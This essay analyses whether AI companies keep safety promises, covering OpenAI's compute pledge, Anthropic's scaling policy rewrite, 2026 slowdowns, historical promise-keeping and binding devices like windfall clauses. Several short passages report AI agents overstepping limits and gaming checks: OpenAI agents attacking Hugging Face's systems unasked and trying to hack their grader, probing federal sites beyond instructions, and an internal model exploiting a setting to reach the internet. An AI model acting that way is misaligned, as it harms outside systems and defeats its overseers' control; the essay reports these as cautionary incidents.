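### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

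The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said that it had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones.

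The wording gave OpenAI considerable latitude. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide most of the computing power. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the original amount would be only 1.25 per cent of its total four years later.

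OpenAI ended the effort it had pledged to support less than a quarter of the way through the four years. It could still try to meet the letter of the pledge through other teams, but it seems fairest to say that it dropped the promise before it was due.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of GovAI, which studies AI governance.

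Anthropic built the policy from "if-then" commitments. It listed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people with modest resources make a biological weapon, and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach the next capability level before the safeguards for it were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

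This was a deferred commitment triggered by danger instead of victory. Anthropic had to put the safeguards in place whether it was winning or losing the race, unless an exception in a footnote applied. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to a catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to prevent. Anthropic later broadened it to cover a situation much more likely in a close race. If a rival had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own and would then make the case to the US government for regulation.

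Anthropic did keep one important part of the promise. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They also tighten security for model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Anthropic (2026) explains that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. By that account, it kept this promise on time and found the burden reasonable.

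### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless the escape clause applies | No commitment to pause |
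| Stronger safeguards in future | Anthropic starts from a high level and may go lower if rivals don't match it | Anthropic starts from a lower level and goes higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting model weights from hackers working for governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that does AI research | Anthropic must argue in writing that the risk is acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must pursue its published safety goals once a model can double the 2018–2024 rate of AI progress |
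| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still in force |

Under the new version of its policy, Anthropic considers delay mainly when it has a clear lead. The argument for using a lead to work on safety is now part of a company's written policy. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers clear.

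One of the reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

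Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. It quoted the research organisation RAND, which had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause.

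Anthropic had promised to pause if safeguards proved hard to build, so that difficulty is a weak reason for dropping the pause. Its better argument is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research. This is premise 2 of the win-first argument, which Anthropic had partly accepted in its escape clause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also welcomed two additions. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It will also publish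 a list of safety goals and grade its own progress against them.

Their assessment is still mixed. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have caused it far more trouble than publishing a report that admits a high risk. Anthropic sets the new goals, judges whether it has met them, and calls them "nonbinding". It could instead have promised, for example, a minimum number of safety staff. They also argue that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

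Critics went further and accused Anthropic of going back on its word, saying it had let people believe the pause was binding. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it. Anthropic also benefited from its reputation for caution, since Amodei has written that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. If the promise to pause helped attract them, the company gained from making it, even if a footnote allowed the company not to keep it.

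Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, so the promise to pause counts as "dropped before it fell due". A critic could argue that it counts as "broken", because Anthropic admits it can't always tell whether a model has passed a threshold.

### Two outside assessments

Other companies have also made safety promises, and researchers have tried to score them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks at eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and developing ways to identify AI-generated content.

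Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, while the average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

A "no" could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had published nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their defences against theft. Apple had only five months to act, and some of the other low scorers largely don't develop their own models. High scores are also uncertain because the researchers excluded press reports, so Kahn's evidence about the 20 per cent pledge could not count against OpenAI. The study also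 provides little evidence about whether companies slowed down, because none of the eight commitments required them to.

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. They worked mainly from public documents and press reports, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

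Several of the reviewers were already well known for their worries about advanced AI, and Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download and modify their models. The grades therefore depend a good deal on the reviewers' judgement. The finding about pauses depends less on their judgement, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse, but the rewrite can't explain all of the changes, because OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

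### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI was the first to stop, because of an accident. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without being asked. They also tried to hack the program grading their performance. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in July and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

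On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to adopt pacing and set out a three-step plan. Amodei thought that a swarm that was more capable but just as badly aligned could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He also warned that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors.

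1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

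Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice to go "swift to harbor, slow to berth" rests on similar reasoning. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

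*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. None of the posts Berkowitz quotes gave a speed or a date. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was just an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

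OpenAI soon stopped again. In late September it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company then halted training and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the halt followed an incident in which an internal model had exploited a faulty setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

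OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a pause of 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It had tightened its security and cut off internet access during training, so it met its condition for restarting. But that condition depended on OpenAI's own confidence, and three weeks later two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new weaknesses in its internal system.

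Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted to slow down enough to get through the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

- It delayed the pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would go on longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
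- It moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
- It adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

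Amodei also proposed a law that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. The proposal resembles the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, except that a law would bind its rivals too.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted AI companies to agree on the limits and to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits would be "evolving", and the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a "fancy" way of saying there would be none. OpenAI was proposing limits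 to its rivals and did not promise to stop at any particular level.

### Was Anthropic keeping its old promise?

Amodei's explanation of the delay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), is close to the reasoning of Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic put off the training because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. This was in effect an if-then pause, nine months after the company stopped promising one. It gives premise 4 some support, because a company at or near the front gave up time for safety when no law required it to.

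But Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise, so the delay can't count as keeping it. Under the old policy, a critic could have compared Anthropic's safeguards with a published list, at least up to ASL-3, whereas this delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

The promise to embed evaluators has a better claim to have been kept on time. Amodei made it in September, and in October Anthropic gave six METR staff access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published that month, explains that the company can't veto what the evaluators publish but can require narrow redactions. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested using such evaluators to catch cheating on a pacing agreement sooner.

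How much the other steps slow Anthropic down is less certain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it would use up almost half of a three-month lead over a rival. But it is small compared with the speed of AI progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic stopped all such work for six weeks in a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The 14-day wait slows Anthropic even less. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, its researchers would be without the newest one for about two weeks in thirteen, and they could still use the previous one.

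Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. The transfer of more than 100 staff is harder to explain as a natural gap between models, and METR's evaluators may be able to check both.

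The companies also had selfish reasons to slow down. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms they didn't choose, with midterm elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders calling for a ban on the most advanced AI. A slower race also benefits whichever company is ahead. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after its stock market debut, though other news may have helped.

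These motives don't make the steps worthless. Slowdowns by the leading companies matter most, because only those companies can slow the frontier. The steps' main weakness is that each company chose its own and can reverse them. No rule binds all the companies, and in Gan's model such a rule made the difference. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead.

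### What falls due next

The US government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported the first deadlines in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

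| Date | What is due | Where the promise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at all six companies | White House Accord |
| January 2027 | Anthropic starts pre-training its next model, or extends the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress | Amodei's November essay |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls | White House Accord |
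| July 2027 | End of the four years in which OpenAI was to give safety research a fifth of its 2023 computing power | OpenAI's 2023 pledge |
| Every three to six months | A new Risk Report from Anthropic | Version 3.0 of its policy |
| After each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic waits 14 days before using it to improve later models | Amodei's November essay |

Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments for vague wording and for giving the public no way to find out whether companies kept them. The Accord improves on them by setting dates and requiring auditors. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and neither deadline requires them to slow down.

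January's decision on pre-training will be harder to judge. If Anthropic starts on time, that could mean its security and alignment have improved enough, or that it was unwilling to fall further behind. METR's staff working inside the company are better placed than any other outsiders to tell which.

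## What did the kept promises have in common, and does AI share it?

METR's staff may soon know whether Anthropic is keeping its word, but most people have to judge AI companies' promises from outside. One way is to ask how the promises people kept in the past differed from the ones they broke. The table below compares 18 promises from outside the AI industry. AI companies' own promises follow, as a check on the pattern.

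Here, a promise has a fixed date if the claimants could have worked out when it was due without asking the promiser. Pressure means they could vote, strike, sue or revolt around that time. A delay is reparable if acting late could still have given the claimants, as a group, most of what the promiser owed them.

| Promise | Fixed date? | In law? | Claimants' means of pressure | Rivalry over? | Delay reparable? | Verdict |
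|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet communism by 1980 | Yes | No | None | No | Yes | Broken |
| South Korean officers' return to barracks | No | No | Vote, until 1972 | No | Yes | Broken |
| Sharing growth in South Korea | No | No | Strike and vote, from 1987 | No | Yes | Kept late |
| Sharing growth in Brazil | No | No | None | No rival | Yes | Broken |
| Cleaner air in China by 2017 | Yes | No | None | No rival | Yes | Kept on time |
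| Irish Home Rule | No | Yes | Vote | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| Philippine independence, 1916 promise | No | Yes | None | No rival | Yes | Kept late |
| Philippine independence, 1934 promise | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Kept on time |
| Indian self-government, 1942 offer | No | No | Strike and revolt | Yes | Yes | Kept on time |
| 500,000 British homes | Yes | Yes | Vote and strike | Yes | Yes | Kept in part |
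| National Health Service | No | Yes | Vote | Yes | Yes | Kept on time |
| GI Bill, white American veterans | Yes | Yes | Vote | Yes | Partly | Kept on time |
| GI Bill, Filipino veterans | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Partly | Broken |
| Nuclear disarmament (Article VI) | No | Yes | None | No | Yes | Kept in part |
| Destroying American chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | None, but could inspect | Yes | Yes | Kept late |
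| Cleaning up Hanford in 30 years | Yes | Yes | Vote and sue | Yes | Partly | Broken so far |
| Privacy of WhatsApp users | Yes | No | None | Yes | No | Broken |
| Doubling Facebook's safety staff | Yes | No | Vote | Yes | Partly | Kept on time |

The promisers kept six of these promises on time, three late and two in part, and broke seven. No single feature cleanly separates the kept promises from the rest.

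| Feature | Kept on time with the feature | Kept on time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 4 of 10 | 2 of 8 |
| In law | 3 of 10 | 3 of 8 |
| Claimants had means of pressure | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Rivalry over | 5 of 11 | 1 of 7 |
| Delay reparable | 4 of 13 | 2 of 5 |

Whether the rivalry had ended made the largest difference to whether promises were kept. Four promises fell due during a rivalry, and the promisers kept none of them on time. An unfinished race is a convenient excuse for delay, as when the Soviet government blamed foreign threats for postponing its tax cut. The record gives the win-first argument some support, because winners did sometimes keep their promises once the race was over. But most of the winners who kept them on time still needed votes or cooperation from the people they had made them to.

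Writing a promise into law made no visible difference to whether it was kept, since a legislature can repeal what it has passed. People were also no more likely to keep their promises on time when a delay would do lasting harm.

Dates and pressure seem to help, and either can partly make up for the lack of the other. All six promises kept on time had at least one of them, and the three promises with neither (Brazil's, the 1916 promise to the Philippines and Article VI) were not kept on time. With so few cases, this could easily be luck. Three promises picked at random from the 18 would have a 27 per cent chance of including none of the six kept on time.

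Some of the coding is also open to dispute, and a few changes would alter the pattern.

- If the end of a war counts as a fixed date, and so does the next election in the case of the NHS, then promisers kept six of 13 dated promises on time and none of the five undated ones.
- If fear of unrest in China counts as pressure, the score for pressure rises to five of ten, against one of eight without it. If the Indian offer drops out because the Congress party refused it, the advantage narrows to three of eight against two of nine.
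- If Facebook's rivalry never ended, because TikTok took MySpace's place, the score for finished rivalries falls to four of nine, against two of nine for the rest.
- If Hanford's clean-up counts as late and Brazil's promise as kept in part, the number of broken promises falls from seven to five, but none of the scores for punctuality changes.

Pairs of similar cases are more informative than these totals. The United States kept to schedule on Philippine independence only once it had set a date. Governments did better at disarming under the chemical weapons treaty, which had deadlines and inspectors, than under Article VI, which had neither. White veterans, who could vote, did better than Filipino veterans, who couldn't. The cases in each pair also differ in other ways, such as how much the promiser still wanted what it had agreed to give up.

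### What election pledges add

Political scientists have a much larger sample, drawn from party manifestos. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, and its findings contradict the popular view that parties break their promises. Thomson and colleagues' 2016 draft, which has a slightly smaller sample, reports that parties that took office kept 59 per cent of their pledges at least in part (5,044 of 8,547). The figure was 86 per cent in Britain, where every government in the sample was a single party with a majority.

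By the same loose standard, the promisers in the table above kept 11 of 18 promises, or 61 per cent. The similarity is a coincidence, since those cases are not a random sample.

Election pledges are also easier to keep than most deferred commitments. Governing parties made 755 pledges to leave something as it was, and they kept 89 per cent of those. Without them, the overall rate falls to 56 per cent. The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if they could test it, which ruled out "we support fair treatment for all" and would probably have ruled out Brazil's promise to divide the cake.

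Some pledges would have been fulfilled no matter who made them. In Germany, 45 per cent of the pledges by parties that ended up in opposition were at least partly fulfilled, often because the government wanted the same thing or the policy was uncontroversial. So making a promise has a smaller effect than the 59 per cent suggests.

The most important difference is that a party still depends on voters after it wins. Winning an election gives it the power to keep its promises, but it will need the same voters again within a few years, and its opponents will tell them what it failed to do. A company with a decisive lead in AI might need much less support from anyone.

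### Would people still have leverage over an AI winner?

AI companies' promises so far fit the pattern fairly well. OpenAI dropped its profit cap and its pledge of computing power, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, while the race was still going on. Only the computing pledge had a date, and the people who stood to benefit could do little to enforce any of the three. But Anthropic also adopted its ASL-3 safeguards on time, though it had no fixed date and faced no pressure from anyone who could vote or sue, and it let in evaluators within weeks of saying it would. It could afford both steps and still keep competing.

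More importantly, claimants may not keep the leverage they have now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also depend on people for work, taxes and military service, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI can do the work more cheaply, governments and companies will depend less on people, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

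In their account, a firm that insists on human workers loses business to one that doesn't. Strikes then become much less of a threat, and governments begin to raise their revenue from AI profits instead of wages. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that may soon disappear, which makes them even easier to replace. The companies that benefit can spend their profits lobbying against attempts to reverse the process. People might remain rich while losing influence, or eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably.

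A related argument, called the intelligence curse, compares such a state to one funded by oil. A government with oil revenue doesn't need a skilled and productive population to pay its bills, so it tends to invest less in ordinary people. A government or company funded by AI revenue would have the same incentive.

But oil states differ. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it saved much of the oil money for its citizens. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generous benefits but give them little say in government. In the industrial cases too, growth brought people money more readily than rights. This suggests that people who want a say in an AI economy should secure it before the revenue arrives.

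Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast, and parts of it may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. People could also keep political power after losing economic power. Pensioners can't go on strike, but in many democracies they successfully defend their benefits by voting. A sceptic would reply that pensioners have working relatives and live in states that still depend on workers, so their case doesn't show how a government would treat a population it hardly needed.

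In a simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers could therefore feel secure shortly before losing their bargaining power. If an AI company promised to share the gains after the transition, the promise would fall due when workers were least able to insist on it. The declining state in Fearon's model is in the same position.

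AI also differs from most of the 18 cases because the harm from a delay might be permanent. If people lose control of a superintelligence, or a small group uses one to make its rule unshakeable, nobody may have the power to keep the promise later, so delaying a promise about safety could amount to breaking it. Promises about money can more easily be kept late, though not for people who die or lose their homes while they wait.

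Wealth is one of two things that could make AI promises easier to keep than the older ones. Thomson and colleagues found that political parties were more likely to keep their pledges when the economy was growing, though not in every part of their sample. But wealth helps more with promises to share money than with promises to slow down or give up power.

AI might also help check whether promises are kept. Companies restrict human inspectors partly because an inspector who reads their training records learns their secrets. An AI inspector could read all the records, report only whether the company had broken an agreed rule, and keep no copy. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, which is difficult when the best AI systems come from the companies under inspection.

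### How reliable must the winner be?

Suppose a careful company can either accept enforceable duties now, which may slow it down, or promise to accept them after it wins. We can calculate how trustworthy that promise has to be before other people should prefer to wait by scoring each outcome according to how good it is for them.

- The company wins and keeps its promise: 1.
- The company wins and breaks its promise: u.
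- A rival wins: v.

Let a be the company's chance of winning if it binds itself now, b its higher chance if ethics waits, and k the chance that it keeps its promise after winning. If it binds itself now, the expected score is

a + (1 − a)v

and if ethics waits, it is

b[k + (1 − k)u] + (1 − b)v

Waiting gives the higher score only if

k > [(a/b)(1 − v) + v − u] / (1 − u)

If a = 0.5, b = 0.7, v = 0.2 and u = 0.3, binding now scores 0.6 and waiting scores 0.27 + 0.49k, where k is the chance of keeping the promise. Waiting is therefore better only if k is above about 67 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

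| What changes | Chance of keeping the promise must exceed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| A broken promise leaves people with nothing (u = 0) | 77% |
| A broken promise still leaves people fairly well off (u = 0.6) | 43% |
| Binding now costs the company much of its chance of winning (a = 0.3) | 35% |
| Binding now costs it little (a = 0.6) | 84% |
| Binding now costs it nothing (a = 0.7) | 100% |

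The win-first argument is strongest when accepting ethical limits now would almost certainly lose the race, or when even a winner that broke its promise would be far better than the rival. Someone who believes that the rival is a ruthless dictatorship and that any safety rule would lose the race can reasonably accept a fairly unreliable promise to take up ethics after winning.

If binding itself now would not slow a company down, waiting is at best equally good, and only if the company is certain to keep its word. Much therefore depends on which promise the company wants to postpone. Holding back a model takes time, so a and b may differ widely, but signing away a share of future profits takes almost none, unless it puts off investors. A company that says sharing must wait until it has won needs to explain how committing to share now would slow it down. A rule that binds every competitor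 equally also narrows the gap between a and b, because no rival under the rule can use the extra time to overtake.

Nobody knows k for an AI company. Election pledges are a useful comparison because the politicians who make them have to face the voters again. Even counting partial fulfilment, the figure for those pledges is 59 per cent, below the 67 per cent required in the starting case. This doesn't settle the matter, since the required figure could be much lower, but anyone who recommends waiting in the starting case is expecting the winner of the AI race to keep its promises more reliably than a typical elected government does.

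The calculation assumes that a bound company always does what it agreed to, which favours binding. If the bond held only 90 per cent of the time, the required chance in the starting case would fall from 67 to 60 per cent. The calculation also ignores the possibility that an unrestrained race makes an accident more likely whoever wins, which favours waiting.

### Ways to bind a promise now

Companies and governments have several ways to make an AI promise harder to break, and each suits a different kind of promise.

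| Device | Best suited to | Who can enforce it | How the promiser might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law with a date | Safety and sharing | Regulators and courts | Persuade legislators to postpone or repeal it |
| Shares held by outsiders | Sharing | The shareholders | Issue more shares, or give outsiders no votes |
| A windfall clause | Sharing | The other party to the contract | Hide profits, or break the contract and pay damages |
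| Outside inspectors | Safety | Whoever acts on their reports | Limit what they see or publish |

A law can bind every company in a country at once, but governments can postpone it. The high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), EU countries agreed to delay them until December 2027 to reduce the burden on European companies. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2026) reports that New York passed the strictest US state law on frontier AI in December 2025, the same month President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws. Setting a date in law can still help, because a government that wants more time has to ask for it in public.

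Shares give outsiders a claim that grows with the company. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of the biggest AI companies' stock as a one-time tax and putting it in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A few weeks later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had floated a voluntary version, with leading AI companies giving 5 per cent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's proposed donation at between 1 and 5 per cent. In a company worth $1 trillion, 5 per cent is about $150 for each American, and half is about $1,500. Neither plan would give anything to people in other countries.

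*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owned shares in them would lose money if it regulated them too strictly. Public ownership might therefore help with fairness while making it harder for the government to insist on safety.

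Anthropic chose a structure that keeps more control inside the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Together with earlier pledges, this would set aside roughly 20 per cent of the shares for public benefit. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and the board decides whether to make the additions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted three days later that the company had not yet said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. With no recipients named, nobody is in a position to demand the money.

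Voting rights matter as much as the size of a stake. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) explains that Anthropic's seven founders hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. Amazon and Google each own more than 13 per cent of the company but have no general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects the other four directors. This limits the founders, but the existing trustees choose new trustees, so the public has no say in who represents it.

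A windfall clause, by contrast, is a contract in which a company agrees in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes one that works like an income tax, with brackets set by the size of the world economy.

| Company's yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in that bracket that it gives away |
|---|---|
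| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, the 20 per cent bracket would start at a profit of about $1.2 trillion, far more than any company makes.

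The best time to sign the clause is early, while nobody expects to owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues gave a company in 2019 a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits and discounted future payments by 10 per cent a year. They put the expected cost at about $650 million, about 60 per cent more than the most generous American company gave in cash in 2015. Recalculating with their assumptions gives a figure closer to $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford. They also argue that American courts would probably allow the clause, because judges assess a company's decision by what was reasonable when it was made.

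The paper says that taxing the profits might well be better than the clause, but that persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a political majority, and that a contract can send money abroad. The clause could also reduce what a company owes under it if the company's taxes rise.

Enforcement is harder. Suppose the company in the example thinks a court is only 30 per cent likely to make it pay. Breaking the contract would then cost an expected $146 billion a year, compared with $488 billion for keeping it. A judge might set low damages because enormous profits had seemed unlikely when the company broke the contract. The company could also sell its technology to a firm that never signed. *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies differences between English and Delaware law that could make the clause harder to enforce in Britain.

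OpenAI's profit cap had a similar purpose, and the company removed it once large profits looked possible. A windfall clause would be stronger if the other party were an independent body with no power to release the company from its promise. A clause that promised shares instead of cash might also be easier to enforce, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that money can't easily replace.

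Inspectors can reveal a breach while there is still time to respond, but they can't force a company to keep its promises. The chemical weapons inspectors reported to governments that could demand an explanation, whereas no regulator has to act on what METR's staff at Anthropic publish. A law could require such inspections from a set date and let a regulator block a model's release until the company had fixed the problems inspectors found.
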